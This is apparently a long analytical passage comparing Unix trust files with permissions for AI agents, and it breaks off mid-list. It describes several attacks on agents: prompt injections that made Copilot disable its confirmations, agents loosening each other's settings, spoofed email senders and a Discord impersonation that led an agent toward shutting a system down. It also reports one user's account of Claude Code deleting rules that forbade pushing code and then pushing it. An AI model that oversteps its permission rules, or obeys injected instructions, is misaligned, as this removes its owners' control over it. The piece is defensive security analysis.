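OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can run commands, read and write files, and control a browser. It receives requests through a program called the gateway. Early versions of the gateway trusted any connection from 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address a computer uses to connect to itself, on the assumption that anyone already on the machine must be its owner.

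Trusting connections from 127.0.0.1 was reasonable on a laptop. But many people placed the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives connections from the internet and passes them on. If the proxy ran on the same computer, every visitor reached the gateway from that address. *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly, 2026) corrected this in January 2026. Proxies normally add a header, a line of extra information that gives the visitor's original address. If the gateway finds such a header and its operator has not listed any trusted proxies, it now treats the connection as coming from outside.

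It is unclear how many people the flaw exposed. HackingPassion, a security blog, reports that O'Reilly found more than 1,800 OpenClaw control panels on the open internet. Eight let anyone run commands, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were somewhere in between.

The CERT Coordination Center reported a similar problem in 1995, when it updated its warning to say that intruders were getting in with forged loopback addresses and told sites to block packets from outside that carried them. Nobody had to forge an address with OpenClaw, because the address was correct but belonged to the proxy.

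The same assumption turned up in other parts of OpenClaw over the following months. OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* describes an optional plugin for Apple's iMessage that accepted messages without the required password if they came from the loopback address. Version 2026.2.12 requires the password. GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (March 2026) concerns Tailscale, a service that joins a user's devices into a private network. OpenClaw was supposed to accept a Tailscale identity in place of a token only for its control panel, but it accepted one for other requests too.

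Some operators had a proxy that checked who a visitor was and passed the visitor's identity to the gateway in a header. The gateway believed the header if the connection came from an address on its list of trusted proxies. If the proxy ran on the same computer as the gateway, the list had to include 127.0.0.1. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, any program on that computer could then connect and claim to be any user. This is nearly identical to hosts.equiv, where the server accepts a user name because the caller's address is on a list. One difference is that Berkeley's software also tried to distinguish root's programs from other users' programs by their port numbers.

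Version 2026.5.18 refuses such connections from the loopback address unless the operator explicitly allows them. SecureLayer7, a security company, advises operators who allow them to make the proxy supply something another local program could not easily forge, such as a signed statement. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817* describes another flaw, fixed in version 2026.5.22, that let a caller pass as local and obtain an administrator's token. Because upgrading is not quite enough, SecureLayer7 also tells operators to check the file of approved devices and delete any they do not recognise.

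### Display names, senders and brand names

In these cases ordinary code made the wrong decision, but sometimes the language model makes it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test on Discord, a chat service where anyone can change the name displayed beside their messages. A tester took the display name of the agent's owner and asked for privileged actions. In the channel where the tester and the agent had already been talking, the agent checked the tester's Discord user ID, which never changes, and refused. The tester then opened a new private channel under the same name. This time the agent relied on the name and the tone of the conversation, and began preparing to shut down the system.

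Discord had supplied reliable evidence of who was writing, but the agent used it in one conversation and ignored it in the next. Berkeley's server, by contrast, behaved consistently even where it was wrong. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions, but calls this a partial remedy. The model still has to make the comparison. Moving the check into ordinary code helps only if the code compares the right identifier. In CVE-2026-53823, one of the OpenClaw flaws that SecureLayer7 lists, the list of people allowed to give the agent orders through Slack identified them by display name, which can be changed.

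Email assistants have a related weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude with access to a mailbox. Text in the body of one email caused each assistant to treat part of that email as a second one, from a person who had sent nothing. The mail system had recorded the true sender correctly, but the assistant reads the sender's address and the body as one stretch of text, so an attacker can write a body that resembles the start of another message. The assistant needs the sender's identity in a form that the body cannot imitate. Stricter sender checks at the mail server would not help.

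Agents may also rely on labels when they choose a peer for a task. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tests this with an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among four others. The orchestrator sees a label giving the maker and version of each agent's model, and in some runs the experiment swaps two labels without moving the models. If the orchestrator then divides the work differently, only the labels can account for the change. This is a milder problem than a false login, since the label does not give access to an account. But it can still lead the orchestrator to send a task and its data to an agent it would otherwise have passed over.

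### Agent Cards

In the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file it publishes at a standard web address. In version 1.0.0, the card can have up to 14 fields, including the agent's name, its abilities, the address for sending it work and the way to log in. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis, calls the card "self-asserted" and the only basis for trust in everything that follows.

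According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), the protocol lets the publisher sign the card cryptographically, so a reader can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. But the signature is optional, and so is authentication between the agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an unsigned card still conforms to the specification, which recommends only that clients verify signatures when they find them.

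The danger of an unsigned card depends on how the client gets it. Usually, the client fetches the card over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, from the website of the organisation that runs the agent. HTTPS proves cryptographically that the client has reached the domain it asked for, which is much stronger evidence of identity than ucbmonet had about its callers. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) therefore overstates the danger in the usual case when it describes the cards as "broadcast across peer-to-peer networks" and warns that attackers could alter unsigned ones to redirect work to their own machines. HTTPS gives less protection when the client gets the card from a registry, a directory run by a third party. It then proves only the registry's identity, and an unsigned card could have come from anyone whose entry the registry accepted.

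A correct domain also does not guarantee an honest description. Bellovin makes this point about email, citing an early fraud in which messages listed paypa1.com as their origin, with a digit 1 in place of the last letter of "paypal", and really did come from that domain. An agent at a lookalike domain can likewise publish a card that is technically authentic but describes a service the agent does not provide.

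### How close the matches are

Bellovin's distinction between Berkeley's programs and the TCP/IP standards also applies to the agent cases. Most of the faults were in a product or its configuration, and only the Agent Card problem is in a protocol.

| Case | Where the fault lay | Match with the r-commands |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | The product as shipped; customers had not misconfigured it | Very close. The platform believed a calling program's unproved statement about the user. |
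| OpenClaw, trusted proxies | The program's rules, combined with a setting that same-computer proxies required | Very close. An address on a list could vouch for any user. |
| OpenClaw, loopback address | An unsafe default that did harm once an operator added a proxy | Close, but the address was genuine and belonged to an intermediary. |
| Discord display name | The agent's instructions and the model's judgement | Partial. Reliable evidence was available, and the agent did not always use it. |
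| False email sender | The way the assistant presents messages to the model | Slight. The mail system had the right sender, and the model misread the text. |
| Unsigned Agent Card | The protocol, which makes signatures optional | Partial. HTTPS usually proves the domain, but nothing proves the description. |

Where a fault lies affects how quickly anyone can fix it. ServiceNow could protect most of its customers within a week because it runs their systems. OpenClaw's developers could change a default, but each operator then had to install the new version. An optional signature in a protocol is harder to fix, because a client that rejects every unsigned card cuts itself off from agents that comply fully with the standard. An organisation can require signatures among its own agents today, but requiring them between organisations is practical only once most publishers sign their cards. Publishers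 have little reason to start as long as clients accept unsigned ones.

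## Permissions that last until someone removes them

Even perfect proof of identity would not have fixed the other weaknesses of a trust file. If ucbmonet had verified that a request came from omar on ucbkim, the line `ucbkim omar` in ruth's .rhosts would still have given omar access to ruth's whole account, for any purpose, until someone deleted the line.

### What administrators found in .rhosts files

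The NAS facility, a supercomputing centre at NASA's Ames Research Center, had more than 300 Unix computers and over 1,500 users, most of them at other sites. In early 1990 Dan Farmer, then at CERT, asked the facility for copies of its users' .rhosts files. In *Who's Trusting Whom?*, Crabb (1994) describes refusing because the files were sensitive, and instead writing a short program to count the entries. Some users had 20 or 30 entries for machines all over the internet. A later report on a single workstation lists one user with 69. Crabb also found entries for machines that no longer existed, which were a risk because anyone who later obtained a machine's old name would also get its access.

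In 1993, Farmer and Venema reported a wider, informal survey in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, covering about a dozen sites with over 200 machines and 40,000 accounts. On average, almost a tenth of a site's accounts had a .rhosts file, and each file listed six trusted machines. Files with more than a hundred entries were not uncommon, and a few had over five hundred. Every site connected directly to the internet trusted a user or machine elsewhere, so its security depended partly on people its administrator did not supervise. Ordinary sites were probably no better, because nearly all the administrators in this sample knew a great deal about security.

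Many entries admitted more people than their owners intended. The survey found quite a few wildcards, which Crabb says users sometimes added out of ignorance. Other users wrote comments in their files after a "#", as they would in a script. Most Unix systems read the "#" as a machine name, so an attacker who controlled the name records for an address could name the machine there "#" and log in.

Entries also gave people more access than they needed. Users at NASA often listed one another just to copy files back and forth, and some told Crabb that the other person never logged in, but the entry still gave access to the whole account. In one case the owner hardly used the account, while two assistants at different universities worked in it. The owner did not think this broke any rule.

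### One added line as a way back in

Owners rarely looked at their .rhosts files, so intruders could hide entries there that gave them access. Intruders from Australia once broke into NASA's machines, created a .rhosts file for the standard account "bin" with a single wildcard entry, and added similar entries to several users' files. Staff found them within several weeks, which Crabb considers lucky. Changing every stolen password would not have kept the intruders out, since the new entries let them in without one. The attacker who forged packets to Shimomura's workstation in 1994 could run one command, and likewise used it to add a line to root's .rhosts.

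An intruder could add an entry without logging in. Farmer and Venema show that if a site shared a disk with the whole network, an outsider might be able to write a .rhosts file into a home directory on it. Older versions of sendmail, the standard Unix mail program, would append the text of a message to any file the sender named, including someone's .rhosts. An error that let an outsider write a few words to one file therefore gave them access to an account until someone removed the entry.

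Some of the odd entries in the 1993 survey may have come from such attacks. Farmer and Venema found .rhosts files that listed "Message-Id:" as a trusted machine. "Message-Id:" is a standard email header, and the sendmail attack left header lines in the file. Farmer and Venema mention these entries as a reason not to leave a site's security to its users, but users may not have written them.

Intruders exploited these weaknesses for years. A CERT/CC advisory last revised in September 1997 lists a plus sign in hosts.equiv and the presence of any .rhosts file among the ways intruders had first entered a large number of compromised systems.

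### Audits, bans and nightly resets

Administrators first tried to find bad entries automatically. *The Cops Security Checker System* (Farmer and Spafford, 1990) presents COPS, a free set of scripts that looked for common Unix weaknesses, including a hosts.equiv file that admitted too many machines. Over half the systems tested had some problem that could give an intruder root, though not necessarily one involving trust files. COPS reported problems but left administrators to fix them, on the grounds that standard practice at one site could be an unthinkable risk at another.

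The first version of the NASA audit program produced close to 300 reports a week, some of them five to ten pages long. It flagged every entry whose user name differed from the account owner's, but that name could belong to another person or be the owner's login name on another machine. To find out which, Crabb searched the facility's user database, then queried the remote machine, and finally wrote to the owner. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if each entry had stated its purpose. After several months Crabb built a database of users' alternative names, so that the weekly report listed only entries that probably broke the rules. The facility warned offenders once or twice before disabling their accounts.

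For root's .rhosts files, NASA instead used a scheduled job that replaced the file on every workstation each night with a master copy, because staff sometimes added an entry for a test and forgot to remove it. According to Crabb, this "ensures temporary entries are really temporary". Unapproved entries therefore lasted at most a day, without any change to the r-commands.

Other sites banned .rhosts files altogether. Farrow suggests enforcing such a ban with a scheduled script that searches every home directory for them. The German government's information security agency later published a stricter rule, *S 5.20 Use of the security mechanisms of rlogin, rsh, and rcp*. It requires both kinds of trust file to be absent, or else empty and closed to ordinary users. It also recommends turning off the r-commands and replacing them with Secure Shell, which protects remote logins cryptographically.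 NASA could not easily follow such a rule in 1994, because many of its distant users relied on .rhosts to run interactive graphics programs.

### The same properties in agents' permissions

Permissions for AI agents often share the properties of a line in .rhosts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes people sharing their own credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys, and granting them broad access. It warns that falling back on these practices will "resurrect vulnerabilities" that specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. The post draws on public comments and discussions with companies in the field but gives no figures, so it is better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are.

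An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program presents when it uses another company's service. Giving an agent a key is often the fastest way to get the agent working. The agent may run for only a few minutes, but the key remains valid afterwards. A key is worse than a .rhosts entry in one respect, because it works for anyone who has a copy. Someone who copied the line `ucbkim omar` still had to pose as omar on ucbkim. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

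Many API keys give access to everything a service offers. This matters more for an agent than for a conventional program, because an agent given a broad instruction may try several routes to its goal, including tools and data that nobody expected it to use. NIST adds that even a tightly restricted agent may come across an abandoned credential and use it. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang (2026) found an unintended route on the machine running the agent OpenClaw. Huang had given the agent a token with limited access to GitHub, a service that stores code. But Huang also worked on that machine through the editor VS Code, and the editor's connection exposed Huang's own GitHub login. A program on the machine could use that login to copy all of Huang's code, including private projects unrelated to the agent's task.

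Coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a programmer's project, often ask before they act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". For a command, according to Anthropic, this saves a rule in a settings file that applies to every future session in the same project. The rule records the command but not the task it was needed for. It can also cover a family of commands. A rule that allows everything beginning with `git`, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, also allows an option that makes git run a different program. To limit what people save by accident, Claude Code offers the permanent answer only when the prompt can show everything it would allow, and approval to edit files ends with the session.

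An employee can give an agent a personal login without telling the employer, much as ruth could edit .rhosts without telling the administrator. The employer may find this harder to detect than Crabb found .rhosts entries. Every .rhosts file had the same name and was in a home directory, so a short script could count the entries. Sharing a password adds no line to any file, and the service that receives the password may be unable to tell the agent from the employee. A count like the 1993 survey would therefore miss many of the grants people make to agents today.

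**Permitted peers.** Agents also keep lists of other programs whose requests they accept, such as OpenClaw's file of approved devices. An attacker who gets onto such a list can stay there after the flaw that let them in is fixed, which is why upgrading alone did not fully repair one of the OpenClaw flaws. Claude Code has a stricter check on messages between a user's own sessions. A session running without permission prompts normally holds an incoming message until the user approves it, unless the sending session reports that it is also running without prompts. The user can set a different rule in advance.

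### Agents that edit each other's settings

A coding agent's settings file is the closest match to a writable .rhosts file. It records what the agent may do without asking, and it is often in the project folder where the agent works. An attacker who can get the agent to edit the file can therefore change the agent's permissions.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2025 with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent in VS Code. His post *GitHub Copilot*, on the blog Embrace The Red, explains that Copilot could change project files without approval and that the changes took effect immediately. Rehberger placed a prompt injection in a source code file. When Copilot read the file, it edited the project's settings to turn off all confirmation requests, then ran a command Rehberger had chosen. He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025 to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and makes VS Code,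 and Microsoft fixed it that August.

Developers often run more than one coding agent in the same project, however, and in September Rehberger demonstrated a new attack that exploits this. The programmer Simon Willison summarises it in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (2025). By then, well-designed agents could no longer loosen their own settings, but an injected instruction could lead one agent to loosen another's. The second agent, freed of its restrictions, could then do the same for the first. Rehberger wrote that the attack was "very possible today" with the tools and default settings of the time.

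The attack still worked six months later. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex on Linux in March. (A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into misusing it.) Both agents generally refused to weaken their own settings, but each would weaken the other's. They recognised the attack when they could see the whole plan, but when each saw only the part that concerned the other agent, the instruction looked like an ordinary edit to a project file. The altered settings took effect the next time someone started the agent they applied to.

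Later versions of Berkeley's ruserok() rejected a .rhosts file that belonged to the wrong user or that other users could change, which stopped omar from adding a line to ruth's file. This remedy does not work between two coding agents on ruth's laptop, because both usually run as ruth, and file ownership cannot show that one has edited the other's settings.

An agent may also change its own permissions when there is no attacker. *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* is one user's account of a session in which two rules in the settings prohibited Claude Code from pushing code to a shared repository. The agent removed both, saying the user would now get a prompt instead. It then immediately pushed the code and offered to restore the original settings. This is a single anecdote, but the agent took the same step that Rehberger had to induce with a hidden instruction.

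### What the vendors changed

Microsoft responded in the next version of VS Code by making the agent ask for confirmation before it edits sensitive files, such as configuration files (Microsoft, *August 2025 (version 1.104)*, 2025). Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* acknowledges that this does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that automatic approval can bypass it.

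Anthropic and OpenAI protect particular folders. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the settings folders of Claude Code and VS Code among those that need extra approval, but not Codex's. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's settings folder and two others as read-only by default, but not Claude Code's. Each company knows best which of its own files are sensitive. Such a list also has to grow whenever someone installs another agent, which is probably why gaps in protection between products have lasted longer than gaps within them.

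A more reliable method is to ignore dangerous settings wherever an agent could have written them. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and a project's settings file can no longer turn it on. This blocks the most damaging change another agent could make to that file, although the file can still include rules approving particular commands.

An organisation can also keep the important settings outside the project, in a file that overrides users' own, much as an option made Berkeley's server ignore users' .rhosts files. Kaplan notes that both Claude Code and Codex support this, but that administrators have to set it up separately for each agent. A sandbox, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach, offers only limited protection because the agent still needs to write to the project. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to one such sandbox, therefore advises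 people to review the files an agent has changed as they would "a pull request from an untrusted contributor", a stranger's proposed change to their code.

### Why people want standing permissions

Neither the r-commands nor agents would be much use if someone had to approve every action. Berkeley's users wanted scripts that ran unattended, and Crabb considered many administrative tasks at NASA very difficult or impossible without root's .rhosts files. An agent that works overnight on a large program also needs to run unattended. If it stops to wait for an answer to its first question, the user may find the next morning that it has done nothing.

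Frequent permission requests may not make an agent safer, even when someone is there to answer them. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. It compares this to a known attack on phone-based login confirmation, in which someone who has stolen a password sends requests until the owner approves one. With agents, this can happen without an attacker sending repeated requests, because the user gets used to approving the agent's own harmless requests without reading them and may then approve a dangerous one the same way.

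Irritation also leads people to create permanent grants. Course slides from UT Austin tell students to add permission rules one at a time, "when a prompt annoys you", and only if they can say why skipping it is safe. The second condition is sensible, but people in a hurry will meet the first more easily. A single command can grant much more. In early 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that users could type `/yolo` in VS Code's chat window to turn on automatic approval everywhere, and suggested using it with a sandbox. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that this removes confirmation prompts in every project, and recommends approval for a single session where that is enough.

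The objections to .rhosts therefore apply to grants that outlast their purpose, cover too much, or are created without the knowledge of anyone responsible for them. They do not show that a person must approve every action. A standing permission to run one project's tests in a sandbox has few of these faults, while permission to run any command in any project has most of them.

### Shorter grants and approved plans

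One middle course is to make permissions expire. NIST recommends giving agents credentials when they need them and only for a limited task, and says the standards for this already exist. Some of those standards can also narrow a token each time one agent passes it to another. Session approvals in coding agents use the same principle on a smaller scale, as did NASA's nightly reset. But expiry limits only how long a mistaken permission lasts. An agent with an hour's access to a whole database can delete it in the first minute, so even short-lived permissions have to be narrow.

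OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a way to narrow an agent's access in advance. A user defines named profiles that list which files Codex's commands may read or change and which network destinations they may reach, then chooses one to suit the task. For example, a read-only profile lets the agent inspect a project but not edit it. The user considers the limits once, and the agent can then work within them without interruption.

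Another proposal, which NIST mentions as a possible way to reduce consent fatigue, is for the user to approve a whole "flight plan" instead of its separate steps. Claude Code has a mode in which it studies a project and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts it. A person is more likely to read one plan than fifty prompts. But once the user accepts the plan, Claude Code switches the session to a more general mode instead of enforcing the plan step by step. In that mode, the user may still have to approve each edit or may leave most decisions to an automatic check.

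In Claude Code that check is a second language model, which reviews many actions in place of the user. Anthropic has made this the usual starting mode for individual and team subscribers. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so text hidden in them cannot reach it directly. Codex offers a similar reviewer that refuses the most dangerous requests and blocks an action if the review fails. Using a model removes the main weakness of asking a person, who tires of answering. The model can still judge wrongly, and Anthropic says this mode "does not guarantee safety".

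Restrictions, unlike grants, should stay in force when a session grows long. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any code until a review is complete, the reviewing model normally blocks attempts to publish. But it looks up the instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code summarises a long conversation to shorten it. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to save the restriction as a written rule.

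## How one compromised machine or agent opens others

A line in a trust file exposed an account to more people than it named. Suppose ruth's .rhosts on ucbmonet contains `ucbkim omar`, and omar's .rhosts on ucbkim contains `ucbarpa lena`. Lena can log in from ucbarpa to omar's account on ucbkim, and from there to ruth's account on ucbmonet, even if ruth has never heard of her. Each machine admits only a caller listed in its own file, so every check works as intended. When A trusts B, A is also exposed to everyone B trusts, which security specialists call transitive trust.

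### How the 1988 worm used trust files

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) began spreading across the internet, which then connected more than 60,000 computers. It infected VAX and Sun-3 machines running Berkeley Unix or systems derived from it. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, puts the number of infected machines in the thousands, while Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, says "hundreds or thousands". The worm did not delete users' files, but so many copies built up on some machines that they could do nothing else. Its author, Robert T. Morris, had explained in a 1985 paper how to forge a trusted machine's address.

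The worm did not forge addresses. Two of its ways in were programming errors, one in the finger server, which reports who is using a machine, and one in the mail program sendmail. The others needed no error. They used rsh and a related service called rexec, which runs a command for anyone who supplies an account's name and password. On an infected machine, say ucbmonet, this part of the attack went roughly as follows:

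1. The worm read hosts.equiv and root's .rhosts, and gave the machines they listed priority as targets, after network gateways but ahead of addresses chosen at random.
2. On each target it first tried rsh, asking for the account with the same name as the one it was running under. If that failed, it tried the finger and sendmail errors.
3. Between attacks it guessed passwords. Unix let anyone read users' encrypted passwords, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and compare the results. It tried variations on each user's name, then 432 words of its own, then the machine's online dictionary.
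4. Once it had ruth's password, it read her .rhosts and the file that forwarded her mail, since both tended to name other machines where she had accounts. It tried the same password there through rexec.
5. If the other machine refused the password, the worm used it to log in as ruth on ucbmonet itself, then ran rsh from her account.

The last step was necessary because the installed rsh program sent ruth's name only when it ran under ruth's account. That program also met the server's reserved-port rule, so the worm never needed root. The rule gave no protection against an intruder who had taken over a real user's account.

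The worm used trust files to find other machines to attack. These files list the machines whose users may log in to the current machine, not the machines it can reach, but Spafford notes that people often set up trust in both directions. An administrator in charge of ten machines would find it easiest to give all ten the same file. Ruth, having listed ucbkim on ucbmonet, probably listed ucbmonet on ucbkim so that she could work from either machine. A listed machine would therefore probably trust the current machine in return, so the worm tried to log in to it. If the trust was not mutual, the only consequence was a failed rsh command.

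The Morris worm could have made more use of trust files. Spafford (1988) points out in *The Internet Worm Program* that the worm's first search for targets oddly skipped users' own .rhosts files. It read a user's .rhosts file only after guessing that user's password. This was often easy, since some sites reported that simple guesses quickly broke more than half their passwords.

Nobody seems to know what share of the infections came through trust. Administrators logged attacks at particular sites, including nearly 150 through sendmail at one site in Utah, but they didn't count successful infections by route across the internet. The finger attack worked only on VAX computers, so the worm must have entered every Sun through sendmail, rsh or rexec. Berkeley's staff noticed the rsh attacks on the first evening, so these were at least common enough to see. But many sites had already blocked the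 simplest rsh attack by refusing remote commands from accounts such as "daemon", which belong to programs rather than people. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because the worm tried rsh first and stopped at its first success, so a machine with all three weaknesses would have counted as a case of trust.

Berkeley's Keith Bostic sent out a correction for sendmail within about twelve hours and one for finger by the following evening, but no such correction was possible for the trust files, because they had worked as designed. Seeley thought rsh and rexec would be far harder to strengthen than finger and sendmail, because users disliked typing passwords on local machines and might write them down if they had to remember many. Spafford thought the only real defence was to remove the trust mechanism and perhaps replace it with the cryptographic system Kerberos.

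### The reachable set

A graph can show how far an intruder could get. Each machine, account or agent is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if control of X gives access to Y. For a trust file, the arrow runs from the machine named in the file to the machine that holds it, so the line `ucbkim` in ucbmonet's file becomes an arrow from ucbkim to ucbmonet. The reachable set of X is everything an intruder can get to from X by following any number of arrows. It can be found by starting with everything one arrow away from X, adding everything one arrow away from those, and continuing until a round adds nothing new.

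Suppose a company runs six agents:

| Agent | Work | Arrows to | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reads and sorts email from outside | Calendar, Documents | Calendar, Documents, Bookkeeping, Payments |
| Calendar | Books meetings | None | None |
| Documents | Files and finds documents | Bookkeeping | Bookkeeping, Payments |
| Bookkeeping | Matches invoices to orders | Payments | Payments |
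| Payments | Pays invoices | None | None |
| Reports | Writes monthly summaries | Documents | Documents, Bookkeeping, Payments |

Each arrow exists for an ordinary reason. Mail can tell Calendar to add meetings and can tell Documents to save attachments. Reports uses Documents to file its summaries. Documents can write to every shared folder, including the one that holds Bookkeeping's settings, and Payments pays whatever Bookkeeping approves.

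An administrator who checked which agents may give orders to Payments would find one sensible entry, Bookkeeping. But four agents can reach Payments, and one of them, Mail, reads messages from strangers. Three separate decisions, possibly by three different people, together let Mail pay invoices, though nobody decided to give it that ability.

The drawing also helps the company choose a repair. If the company moves Bookkeeping's settings to a folder that Documents cannot change, only Bookkeeping can still reach Payments, and no agent loses anything it needs. Removing the arrow from Mail to Documents would also cut Mail off from Payments, but Documents and Reports could still reach it, and someone would have to file attachments by hand.

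An arrow stands for any access, however slight. This simplification was nearly accurate for .rhosts, where an entry opened the whole account. It is less accurate for agents, since Calendar might accept new meetings from Mail and nothing else. The reachable set is therefore an upper limit on what an intruder can do, if the drawing includes every arrow.

### How exposure grows with the number of connections

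Following the arrows backwards gives the number of parties that can reach a particular agent. Call this number k. Suppose that over a year an attacker breaks directly into each of these parties, and into the agent itself, with probability p, and that each break-in is independent of the others. The agent stays safe only if all k + 1 of them do. The probability of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k + 1 times, so the probability that the agent falls is

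`1 − (1 − p)^(k+1)`

With p = 1% and k = 40, this comes to about 34%. The agent's own defences haven't changed, but it is about 34 times as likely to be compromised as it would be alone. Making every party ten times as secure would reduce the figure to about 4%. Cutting k from 40 to 3 would have the same effect and may well be easier.

The average .rhosts file in the 1993 survey listed six machines. If each of those trusted six more and none overlapped, 42 machines could reach the account within two steps. Any overlap would reduce that number, though further steps would increase it.

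The formula makes several assumptions that often fail in practice:

- **Every party is equally likely to fall.** In the example, four agents can reach Payments, so p = 1% gives it a risk of about 4.9%. But Mail reads text from anyone. If its own risk is 10%, the risk to Payments rises to about 13.5%. Moving Bookkeeping's settings would reduce it to 2%.
- **Break-ins are independent.** Parties that run the same software tend to fall together. For a given p, this makes it less likely that at least one of them falls. In the extreme case, where one flaw opens either all of them or none, the agent's risk is just p, but when that flaw appears the attacker gets everything at once. The 1988 worm came fairly close to this, because its victims shared the same faulty programs.
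- **Every path works.** If a break-in at any of the 40 parties leads to the agent only half the time, again independently, the risk falls from 34% to about 19%.
- **The arrows do not change during the year.** A connection that existed for one afternoon adds much less risk than a permanent one.

The 34% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real system. The formula is more useful for comparing designs, because it shows how quickly risk builds up through connections that each look harmless.

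### Programs that trace the paths

The year before the worm, an MIT program called Kuang was already finding paths of this kind on Unix computers. *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* (Baldwin, 1987), a doctoral thesis, describes how Kuang combined a machine's actual file permissions with rules about how Unix behaves and how attackers exploit it. One rule concerned the startup file in each user's home directory, whose commands Unix runs whenever that user logs in. Anyone who can write to a user's home directory can replace this file and have any command run as that user at the next login. Kuang applied such rules repeatedly to work out every privilege each user could obtain, directly or indirectly, and compared the result with what the site meant to allow.

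On one MIT machine, Kuang found a path from any user to root that two wrong permissions had created. Every user belonged to a group that could change tom's startup file. Tom belonged to a staff group that could change dick's startup file, and dick belonged to another group that could replace the password file.

Kuang almost always found a problem the first time it ran on a computer. One system developed serious holes about twice a month, even after a period of learning and with a staff that cared about security. Most of these holes gave every user root access. Kuang could find only paths that its rules described, so it may have missed others.

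Baldwin argued for this approach partly because it let people share more. Administrators at the time relied on rules of thumb, such as letting only root write to the directory that holds the password file. That rule is safe, but it prevents a site from letting a trusted group maintain the system. If the site can calculate what a mistake by one member would expose, it can give the group access and watch for that mistake. Similarly, the company with the six agents can keep the useful arrow from Mail to Documents once it knows where the path leads.

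Kuang analysed one computer at a time. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a Microsoft study, traced paths through an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It addresses what it calls an identity snowball attack, in which an attacker takes over one machine, uses the identities of the people logged in there to enter others, and repeats the process with the people logged in on those. The paper traces the technique back to the 1988 worm.

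They explain the attack using Kerberos, the system Spafford had hoped would replace trust files. When Alice logs in, her machine receives a master ticket, which it keeps so that she doesn't have to type her password again. The machine can use this ticket to obtain a separate one for each service she uses. If she writes a file on Bob's machine, that machine receives only a ticket made for it, which it cannot use anywhere else, so an attacker there gains nothing from her visit. But an attacker on Alice's machine gets the master ticket and can do everything Alice can. The attack works even though the cryptography is sound, because Kerberos is meant to let Alice's machine act for her.

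In the organisation studied, an attacker who took over almost any machine could then take over many more. Some of the privileges that allowed this belonged to people who had since changed jobs, and others had been given to large groups for convenience. The most dangerous came from maintenance scripts that logged in to every machine with one powerful account. Each login left that account's master ticket on the machine, so an attacker who broke into any one machine could gain access to all of them. Changing one such script to avoid this took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

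The Heat-ray program looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would cut off as many paths as possible. It proposes the corresponding changes to an administrator, who accepts or rejects them. It then uses these answers to make more acceptable proposals in the next round. After a few hours of this work, the changes it had identified reduced by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation.

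This is an impressive reduction for little effort, but it comes from a single organisation. The researchers could not easily study more, because the data needed is itself "a map for how to compromise these machines". They also judged the proposed changes by their own guidelines, which they based on discussions with administrators. Another organisation might refuse changes that these guidelines accept.

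### When agents share one token

A parent agent that passes its own token to sub-agents creates the same danger as the maintenance scripts. Suppose the agent that reconciles travel expenses starts ten sub-agents and gives each a copy of the bearer token it received from the office worker. One sub-agent searches for receipts. Another converts currencies and doesn't need the worker's files, but its token opens all of them. The file store cannot tell the eleven holders of the token apart, so an attacker who controls any one of them can reach everything the token opens. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that someone steals the token is about 10.5%.

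Sharing a token also makes it harder to recover from a theft. The file store logs the same token for every agent, so an investigator may be unable to tell which agent the attacker controlled. Cancelling the token stops all eleven agents, whereas an administrator could delete one line from a .rhosts file without affecting the others. Giving each sub-agent its own narrower token, like a Kerberos ticket for a single service, would avoid most of these problems.

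An agent can also get too much access from the platform that runs it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed a test agent on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. The team reported that an attacker could use such an agent to compromise an entire Google Cloud environment. Google then revised its documentation to explain more clearly which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses.

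### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to an AI chat agent called Drift to steal data from many companies. Drift answers visitors' questions on corporate websites. Salesloft, a sales software company, had acquired it the year before, according to The Record. Customers connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where businesses often keep their customer records. Each connection gave Drift a token, and Drift held all its customers' tokens in one place.

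The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, and Google's threat researchers reconstructed the attack in these steps:

1. From March to June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the intruder downloaded code there and added a guest user.
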